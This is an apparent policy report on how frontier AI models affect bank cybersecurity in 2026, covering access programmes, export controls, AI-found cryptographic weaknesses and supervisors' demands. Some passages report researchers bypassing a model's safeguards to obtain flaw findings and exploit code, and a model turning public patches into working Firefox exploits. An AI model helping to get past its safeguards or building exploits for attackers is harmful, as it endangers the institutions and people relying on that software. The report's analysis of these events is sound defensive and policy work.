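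Blocking too many requests hinders defenders, because most users are honest. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are hostile, and that a filter stops 95% of these but also 2% of the honest ones. It blocks 95 hostile requests and 1,998 honest ones, or about 21 honest requests for each hostile one. A stricter filter would catch a few more criminals but block many more defenders. Identity checks reduce this problem, at least for banks that can pass them.

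### Is the head start long enough to fix anything?

Fixing a flaw in shared software takes several steps, and defenders have to finish all of them within the head start. Suppose it takes three weeks to confirm and report a flaw, two weeks to write the patch, four weeks for a supplier to build it into a product and two weeks for the bank to install it. The total is 77 days. The patch-writing time is Anthropic's average in May, and the other figures are assumptions.

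latest useful date to find a flaw = end of the head start − time to fix it

If the head start ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out, it lasted about 143 days. That left defenders 66 days to search, so any flaw they found after 12 June was found too late to fix before the head start ended. If it ended with Fable 5, after 63 days, defenders never had enough time to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic's figures suggest that many real repairs took longer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The usual 90-day deadline for a flaw reported on 22 May was 20 August, six days after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

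Attackers may not need a model as good as the defenders' if they can learn from the defenders' fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attack took about $1,000 of computing. Even if GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview at finding new flaws, it can exploit flaws that better models have helped to fix.

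### What a bank outside the programme gains

A bank without access to Mythos Preview still benefits when others fix flaws in Linux or Firefox, but it gets no help with the code it wrote or how it set up its systems.

The release of GPT-5.5 was partly good news for this bank. It brought attackers closer to the strongest models, but the bank could now use one too, and could apply to OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. Older models were also useful. Anthropic said in May that many models on general sale could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

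Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues smaller security teams should also have advanced tools, instead of leaving them to a few companies with closed models. Open-weight models particularly appeal to banks because they can run them on their own computers without sending confidential code to anyone. But criminals get the same models on the same day. A bank outside the programme probably gains most from the period between the public release of a closed model with good safeguards and the release of an equally capable open-weight model. For GPT-5.5, that period lasted at least four months.

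### How defenders used the time

Companies that could repair their own code used the April head start well. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, and large banks with access were fixing scores of weaknesses by May. Open-source projects benefited much less. In November, about two months after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, Anthropic still knew of patches for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported to these projects.

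In May, Anthropic began supporting a project that helps maintainers handle reports. But at the launch, it had committed up to 25 times as much in credits for its own model as in donations to open-source security groups. In hindsight, more of the money should have gone to the people who fix the flaws.

It is hard to say how much harm the delay prevented. Nobody reported an AI-assisted attack that disrupted the financial system between April and August, but GPT-5.5 was publicly available for nearly all of that time. Safeguards may have helped as much as restricted access did, and criminals may be slow to adopt new tools. By 12 August, four publicly available closed models had completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

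October was more worrying because of a wave of critical flaws, including those in PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes this wave as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also thinks security teams' heavy workload may be a sign that the system is working. The PHP flaws support both views, since defenders used AI to build the exploits that proved the flaws were dangerous, but some attackers struck before the patches came out.

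Defenders' next head start has already begun. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 4 September, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between early January and early April. To finish a 77-day repair by then, defenders would have to find the flaw by 19 October 2026 if the lag is four months, a date that has already passed, or by 17 January 2027 if it is seven.

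## Who should get the strongest models first?

The people who maintain widely used software have the best claim to get the strongest models first, because one repair can protect thousands of firms. It is harder to say who should come next, because every bank has flaws that nobody outside will look for, but each new user of a dangerous model could leak it. In 2026, Anthropic, the White House and European governments argued for months over how many organisations should have Mythos Preview and its successors, and in which countries.

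### The White House objects

In late April, Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more organisations, in addition to the 50 or so that already had it. The White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, based on a Bloomberg report that cited an unnamed official. The first is that more users would create more opportunities for misuse. The second is that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own work with the model, which the National Security Agency was already using.

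Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Later events mostly support this claim. By early June the company had added twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to, and had begun selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It may have obtained more computers by then, but a company that couldn't serve 70 more organisations in April would have struggled to do all this six weeks later.

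The security objection was stronger, because a few people in an online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission from the first day. But OpenAI had just put GPT-5.5 on sale, and it was nearly as good at hacking. Keeping Mythos Preview from 70 vetted companies therefore denied criminals only the extra hacking ability it had over GPT-5.5, plus any help that GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked, which may have been a lot.

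### Europe asks for access

Banks in the euro area had no access. In late April, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the EU to demand it, and the euro area's finance ministers discussed the matter in Brussels on 4 May. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, said Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*.

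The ministers wanted their banks to find their own flaws before attackers did and to keep up with American competitors. Officials also complained that they were judging the risk from rumours. Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* mentions another concern, that US firms would learn early about flaws that left European institutions exposed.

That concern is partly justified. If a US bank finds a flaw in shared software and reports it, European banks can get the patch as soon as everyone else, but by then the US bank has known about the flaw for weeks and may have protected its own machines. The complaint about rumours is weaker, because AISI had published test results for Mythos Preview in April. A minister could learn from those results how capable the model was in general, but not what it would find in a particular Spanish bank.

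Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, was more cautious. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that FINMA warned in April that immediate, broad access would itself pose a systemic risk to Swiss banks. The article explains that the findings could overwhelm the staff who have to deal with them. Large US banks did have to rush to fix scores of weaknesses that spring. But a bank can limit this risk by searching slowly, so the warning is a poor reason to deny banks access. If a bank can repair 20 flaws a week, it can scan one system at a time and pause when the queue gets long.

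Elderson, of the ECB, told banks on 13 May, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", in an interview quoted by Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). He had a point, since GPT-5.5 had been on general sale for almost three weeks. The ECB can demand repair plans and security tests from banks, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out, but it can't supply the model.

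### The June expansion

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has confirmed that it joined, and Crisanto and colleagues also list Swift. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list from the Financial Times of 14 countries described as friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India and Japan. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America.

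Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. This is a sensible way to choose the first members, and it explains why Swift qualified and a regional bank would not.

The size of the possible harm is only half of the calculation, though. What matters is how much access reduces the expected harm:

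benefit of access = people affected by an attack × reduction in the chance of an attack succeeding

Suppose an attack on a large company would affect 100 million people, and access to the model cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 0.8%. In an average year, 200,000 fewer people would be affected. A small payments supplier serves only 5 million people, but its code is poor, and access cuts its risk from 10% to 4%, so 300,000 fewer people would be affected. These numbers are invented, but large companies tend to have better security, so a list based on size alone may leave out some of the firms that would gain most. The supplier would also need enough engineers to make the repairs, which small firms often lack.

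Anthropic did not think giving access to a list of organisations could be enough for long. It wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had grown by 150 organisations in eight weeks, and at that pace it would take about a century to reach 100,000.

### The export directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government sent it a letter putting both models under export controls. The letter required a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

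Accounts of who lost access differ, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

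| Model | Before 12 June | After the directive | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public | No customers | Worldwide from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | A few Glasswing partners | No customers | Approved US organisations after 26 June, others later |
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | At least some partners kept it | Not covered by the order |
| Older Claude models on general sale | Public | No change | Not covered by the order |

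Banks still using Mythos Preview may therefore have lost nothing. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that Cisco and Dragos, a security consultancy, confirmed they still had it. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, probably had no access at the time of the order, because it was still negotiating terms that month and did not start testing the model until around September. The same article, however, reports that ENISA lost access after the order.

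The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. If that is right, attackers could have got the same help from other models. Amazon's report is not public, and Anthropic was defending its own product, but heise online mentions a security researcher who says she has seen the report and also considers the order disproportionate.

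An administration official gave Axios another reason to keep the model locked down: the government first had to strengthen its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This argument for putting the government first would make sense if Fable 5 gave attackers a large new advantage that the government needed time to prepare for. Anthropic's tests suggest it did not, at least not by the method Amazon had found. The order also took the better model, Mythos 5, away from American companies that were using it for defence.

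Those companies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply the model to "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

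Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic added a note to its announcement that day saying access to both models "is now restored", but the announcement describes continuing talks with the government about access to Mythos 5 for other partners in the US and abroad. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations after the controls ended. Foreign partners therefore probably waited longer than the note suggests.

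### Depending on another country's decision

The interruption did little visible harm to banks, partly because the models had been out for only three days, but a future one could do more. Losing a model for three weeks delays only one search if a bank uses it once a month to search its code, but leaves a gap in the bank's defences from the first night if the bank relies on it to read logs overnight and cut off intruders. A bank that relies on a model in this way needs a backup that it has already tested for the job, even if the backup is worse.

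*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose restrictions on Anthropic's models if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Buying from a second American company offers limited protection, because the US government can restrict that company too. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed.

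A supplier's rules can also restrict a bank's access to models. heise online reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs stopped their staff in Hong Kong from using Anthropic's models, apparently because of Anthropic's terms. Goldman's licence agreement prohibits use in Greater China.

An open-weight model avoids these problems, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a bank already has. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and several months behind the best models overall, and a European bank may have doubts about relying on them. Still, an older model on the bank's own computers is a reasonable backup. A European model as good as the American ones would solve more of the problem, but somebody would have to pay to build it and keep it competitive.

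ENISA's experience shows how slow access can be even when both sides want it. Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos around the start of June, and the two then had to agree on what Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* calls "secure access" arrangements. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one difficulty was how far the American company could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. Banks have the same difficulty. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study misuse, and a bank that asks the model about the bank's own weaknesses is sending them to a company abroad.

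The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5. The agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts that week with the five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and ENISA's access to Mythos 5. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was selling Astra to everyone and the export controls had interrupted Anthropic's talks.

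By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had released a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not get. Techzine's source says AISI in Britain did not get it either. When companies release new versions every couple of months, a government that negotiates for each one will usually be testing an old model. ENISA's access also doesn't let a bank in Madrid scan its own code. The Commission is working on a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would be much more useful to banks if they could use it too.

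### A chosen list or identity checks

OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses many security requests. Defenders who pass OpenAI's checks get the same model with fewer refusals. It helps them analyse malware, test patches and show, in a test environment they control, that a published flaw can be exploited. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks on live systems. OpenAI says the main difference from GPT-5.5 is that this version refuses fewer requests, not that it is more capable.

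| | Project Glasswing in spring 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How a bank gets in | Anthropic selects it | It applies and OpenAI verifies it |
| What it gets | A model that is not on general sale | A model on general sale, with fewer refusals |
| Main security condition | It meets Anthropic's security requirements | Its users have logins that resist phishing |
| What other banks get | Weaker Claude models | The same model with standard safeguards |

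A short list of approved users gives the company more control over each one. The company can talk to 50 security teams individually and notice if one of them behaves oddly. With 10,000 users, it has to assume that unauthorised people will get into some accounts. If 1% of organisations leak access, there will be two leaks from a list of 200 and 100 from a programme of 10,000. The larger programme then does less total harm only if its average leak does less than a fiftieth as much damage as an average leak from the list.

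To limit the damage, OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users at the second level, such as requests for help stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. It can also close misused accounts. These limits may well make a leaked account much less useful than a leaked copy of an unrestricted model, but nobody has published a measurement of how much less.

A person can pass an identity check and still lie about their plans. Criminals can also invent a company, as the hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 did to interview one of its engineers for a fake job. Checking only documents might not expose such a company. Reviewers could also ask which systems the applicant is responsible for and confirm the answer with the systems' owner. This would make the check harder to fool but slower.

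To comply with the June directive, Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company that has verified its users may be able to obey such an order by cutting off only the foreign ones. That would be better for American banks, but it might also make governments more willing to issue such orders, since their own firms would barely be affected.

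The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic now sells models with safeguards to the public and offers versions with fewer safeguards to people it has vetted. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 straight on sale but released GPT-5.6 to selected partners first.

### How long the list should be

The case for a short list is strongest in the first weeks. A newly discovered capability may be dangerous in ways that nobody has tested, and the maintainers of operating systems and browsers need time to fix the flaws it reveals. Limited computing power could also restrict access if a model is very expensive to run, though it does not seem to have been the real obstacle in this case. As rivals catch up, which took 16 days in April, a leak gives criminals less that they can't get elsewhere, but waiting does just as much harm to the people left off the list.

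Small banks can be a way into the rest of the system. In 2016, hackers broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and used its connection to Swift to order transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole $81 million. They did not need to breach the New York Fed's own defences, because the orders came from a genuine customer's system. If only large banks in rich countries get the strongest models, such routes stay open, and the large banks may share the losses.

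The argument from shared software is less clear. If 1,000 small banks use the same program for customers' accounts, giving each of them a frontier model would mostly duplicate work, and few have the source code. It would be better to give the model to the supplier, which has the code and can fix it once for everybody. This supports Anthropic's decision to include many suppliers in June. But the supplier can't see that a bank has left an old server connected to the internet. For mistakes like that, each bank needs its own tool, and a model already on general sale may be good enough.

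Fairness between allies is harder to weigh, since a government will usually protect its own banks first. But American officials had a practical reason to help protect European banks too, because US banks trade with them every day and would share the losses if one failed after an attack. Giving American firms priority for a few weeks does Europe little harm, but a delay of several months can use up most of the time in which defenders have an advantage.

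### Access in December 2026

A bank outside the United States has more choice than in May. It can buy GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards, and its security staff can apply to Anthropic for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's newest restricted model as available to vetted defenders through its trusted access programmes. Anthropic's terms make banks in Greater China an exception.

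It is much less clear how many foreign banks have been through this process. Anthropic declined to name its new partners in June, and there doesn't seem to be any public information on how many banks it has approved since or how long approval takes. An application form is better than a closed list, but a bank that waits four months for approval may be no better off than ENISA was.

Small banks mostly depend on their suppliers. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that American community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to deal with the added risk. A bank with no programmers would gain little from access to Mythos 5.2, because it has hardly any code to check and nobody to act on the results.

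Such a bank can now get some of the benefit indirectly. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, and said that partners would soon build the model into their own defence products (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A community bank could buy one of those products without applying for access to the model. It would still have to rely on its main software supplier to scan the program that holds its customers' balances, and it may be unable to check whether the supplier has done so.

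## Should governments test, delay or license new models?

Governments have a good case for testing the strongest models before release. The case for delaying them is weaker, because a delay helps only if defenders can finish fixing their systems before a rival releases an equally capable model. Licensing, which would make it illegal to release a model without official approval, would help governments enforce tests and delays, but it would not make a short delay more useful.

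### The Financial Stability Board's request

Financial regulators supervise banks, not AI companies, so they have to ask other parts of government to deal with the models. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), did so twice in summer 2026. In July, he called for internationally coordinated testing of models before release. On 28 August, he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies.

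Bailey told the G20 that cyber risk was the most immediate concern frontier AI raised for the financial system. He wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. He also warned that faster patching could cause problems if banks' testing and recovery can't keep up. But he saw "significant opportunities" for cyber defence too, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports, and he did not ask governments to stop releases.

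He did ask for support for safe and responsible release "on a global basis", according to a Reuters report by Seers. That is a modest request, but the FSB can't enforce it, because its recommendations do not bind its members, who come from 24 countries and jurisdictions. FSB (2026) says only that the board is looking at what it can do within its mandate.

The word "global" matters, though, because a delay by one company or country may not last long. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own, OpenAI was soon selling a similar model. If the US government had made every American company wait, the delay could have lasted until a foreign open-weight model caught up some months later. A longer delay would need China's agreement.

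### Three approaches to developers

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Cooperation, with occasional orders | Legal duties | Voluntary testing |
| Who tests for the government | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) | EU capacity planned for 2027 | AISI |
| Is approval needed before release? | Not officially | No | No |

The US executive order *Promoting advanced artificial intelligence innovation and security* favours cooperation with developers over mandatory licensing. In practice, the government has gone further, most visibly with the export directive of June 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models"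 and compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons, but he thinks the government's handling of them is smart and proactive. The NSA has more of the necessary expertise than most agencies. But if his account is right, American developers already face something like licensing, without published criteria, deadlines or a way to appeal. A bank planning its defences around a new model can't tell whether the government will delay the model, or for how long.

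The EU relies on a law, the AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term is broader in the Act than in finance and covers serious harm to public safety or the economy. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

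A developer doesn't need permission to release a frontier model in the EU. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand information, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. To use these powers well, the Commission has to be able to check developers' claims, but the EU doesn't plan to have its own evaluation capacity until 2027. The AI Act also gives the EU little power over models that companies don't offer there. In May, for example, European finance ministers asked for access to Mythos Preview, which they couldn't get.

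Britain has the most experience of testing, but AISI can't require developers to give it access to a model, and it reportedly did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. When developers do cooperate, AISI can learn things that no customer could, because it can test a model with the safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra went on sale 88 days before AISI published its Zero Energy results for the model. AISI may have given OpenAI the findings much earlier, but banks had to wait until they were published.

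Developers also restrict models voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. A licence would require similar caution from less careful companies, so a careful company could delay a release without losing customers to a rival.

A licensing regulator would find it hard to decide which models to refuse. A test can show that a model is good at breaking into networks, but that is a reason both to keep it from criminals and to give it to a bank's security team. The regulator would also have to judge how well the safeguards work, how many defenders need the model and how soon others will have one like it. It could easily get this wrong, and either approving a dangerous model or refusing a useful one would do harm. Requiring only a test and a few weeks'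 notice to the makers of critical software before release would avoid most of this difficulty, although it would not stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model.

### Why payments depend on cryptography

In late 2026, governments faced a harder case than software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet security while testing its unreleased models.

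The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) writes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that cryptography protects everything people do online that involves money. In a payment, encryption scrambles the message so that nobody else can read it, and a digital signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has changed it. An attacker who could forge signatures might pose as a bank's website or send payment instructions that appear to come from a customer. Software makers also sign their patches, so the attacker might disguise malware as a security update.

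Neither the companies nor the US government has said which algorithms are affected. Soghoian (2026) collects the available clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of securing web connections, are affected. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that a widely used elliptic curve was "broken". Nobody has officially confirmed either account.

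Cryptographers can call an algorithm "broken" even when the attack on it is still too slow to use. They measure an algorithm's strength by the number of steps the best known attack needs, which is about 2¹²⁸ for a common 256-bit elliptic curve. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 11 trillion years. If somebody found an attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still take 40,000 years. If a later improvement cut the number to 2⁸⁰, the attack would take two weeks.

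The last two attacks are invented, but they show how officials can call for urgent action and deny an emergency on the same day. On 2 December, the NSA told owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to new algorithms immediately. That day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

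### Why an ordinary patch is not enough

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL was a mistake in one library's code, which its maintainers could correct. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses the algorithm, however well written, and the only complete solution is to replace the algorithm.

Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than today's. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US standards agency, NIST, published the first of these standards in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to them.

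The change takes so long partly because both ends of a connection have to make it. If a bank switches entirely to a new algorithm, a customer whose old phone doesn't support it can't connect. The bank therefore has to keep the old algorithm running for a while, and an attacker may be able to exploit it. Some equipment, such as payment terminals and cash machines, may have the old algorithm built in. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

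Replacing the algorithm also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can, in a release quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Cryptographers often use a rule proposed by Michele Mosca to judge whether an organisation has left the change too late. It has if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until an attack works

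Suppose a bank's data must stay secret for five years, the switch takes three and a practical attack is six years away. Five plus three is more than six, so the bank is already late, and attackers will be able to read about two years' worth of its messages while they are still sensitive. To prevent forged payments, the bank only needs to finish the switch within six years, because a thief can't forge payments retroactively.

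Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The move will take them months, even though they are young companies with few old systems. A bank with thousands of cash machines and 30-year-old programs will probably take much longer.

Moving too fast is also risky. Soghoian expects a rushed change to cost far more than a planned one and warns that it could take down important systems.

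### The reported pause

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, with any further work to go to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds Google to the companies asked. Its unnamed sources say that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and that Google's work nearly stopped in November.

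Official statements leave it unclear whether the government asked for a pause and whether companies agreed to one. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They neither announced nor denied a pause. VandeHei says the administration asked for one but that it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

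There probably was a request, since several news organisations report one from their own sources, but it may have been less formal than "pause" suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded willing to cooperate. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how it is done and who sees the results.

Reuters also reports that the NSA is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms. It is unclear whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. They would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong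 encryption.

### The case for delay

Delaying new models would give banks and everyone else more time to replace the old algorithms. The extra time matters more here than with an ordinary flaw, because the repair takes years instead of weeks.

Keeping the findings secret may not be enough, since somebody could steal them. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could use stolen work to make progress on breaking encryption itself, and he points out that the AI companies are responsible for their own security. A pause in this one field would keep companies from producing new findings that could be stolen, and they could still improve their models in other ways, including at finding and repairing software flaws.

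### The case against delay

A pause by American companies doesn't stop anyone else. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. If the lead is instead four to seven months, as AISI estimates, the loss is between a quarter and a half.

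Those calculations assume that Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, which nobody outside China can be sure of. But the change takes years, so a pause of a few months is too short, and a pause of several years would probably outlast the lead. A delay therefore can't give banks the time they need unless rivals pause too.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wants companies to disclose dangerous findings carefully but continue the research. She argues that people have reason to trust an algorithm only after experts have tried hard to break it (Goldwasser, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view on testing algorithms has been standard among cryptographers for decades.

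The argument against a pause is especially strong now, because the replacement cryptographic algorithms are newer than the ones they replace. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, in July. No production system was affected, but if banks had already put HAWK into millions of payment terminals, they would have had to start again. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), said there "could not be a better time for AI to get good" at this work, since the world is still choosing its new algorithms. A pause would take away the best tool for testing those algorithms just as governments are telling everyone to adopt them faster.

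The proposed rules have drawbacks. Many leading cryptographers are not American, and Reuters' sources say some fear that the government will classify their own work and bar them from seeing it. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so if it gets the first look at a weakness, it may be tempted to keep it secret for spying. That would leave banks exposed to anyone else who finds it.

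Overall, the arguments favour keeping the methods secret for a time but continuing the research under tight security. The strongest objection is the risk of theft. If the companies can't protect their results from a foreign intelligence service, more research could help attackers before it helps defenders. In that case the government should help the companies improve their security, because an intruder could also steal the models that made the discoveries.

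Governments can advise banks without revealing methods of attack. Banks need to know which algorithms are most urgent to plan the change sensibly, but Soghoian complains that NIST's statement of 3 December named none. The NSA's guidance is more useful. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it tells operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. A similar list for banks and payment companies would tell them what to replace first.

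## What are governments asking banks to do?

Governments are mostly asking banks to do what existing rules require, but much faster. Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of authorities in 11 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports bank supervisors. They found that authorities were building on their existing cyber risk rules instead of writing new ones for frontier AI. Banks already had to keep inventories of their systems, install patches, control who can log in and plan for breakdowns. Supervisors now want them to do this more quickly and more often, and want boards to treat it as their own responsibility.

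General security rules are a sensible starting point. A bank repairs a flaw the same way whether a person or a model found it, and it often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so a rule for AI attacks alone would be hard to apply. But a general duty to patch promptly leaves unclear whether two weeks is still prompt. Supervisors differ mainly in how hard they press banks to answer that question.

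| Authority | Main step in 2026 | What it asks of banks |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Letter to chief executives, July | Submit an action plan by 31 October |
| UK authorities | Joint statement, May, and non-binding practices, November | Review and speed up defences, with no public deadline |
| US Federal Reserve | Speeches and testimony | No formal AI cyber expectations as of late May |
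| US Treasury and other departments | Gold Eagle clearing house, July | Report flaws voluntarily |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular and task force, June | Check defences against attacks at machine speed |
| Japan's regulator and central bank | Joint formal request | Take short-term measures |
| Australian regulators | Letters, roundtables and a checklist for boards | Strengthen the basics and share findings |

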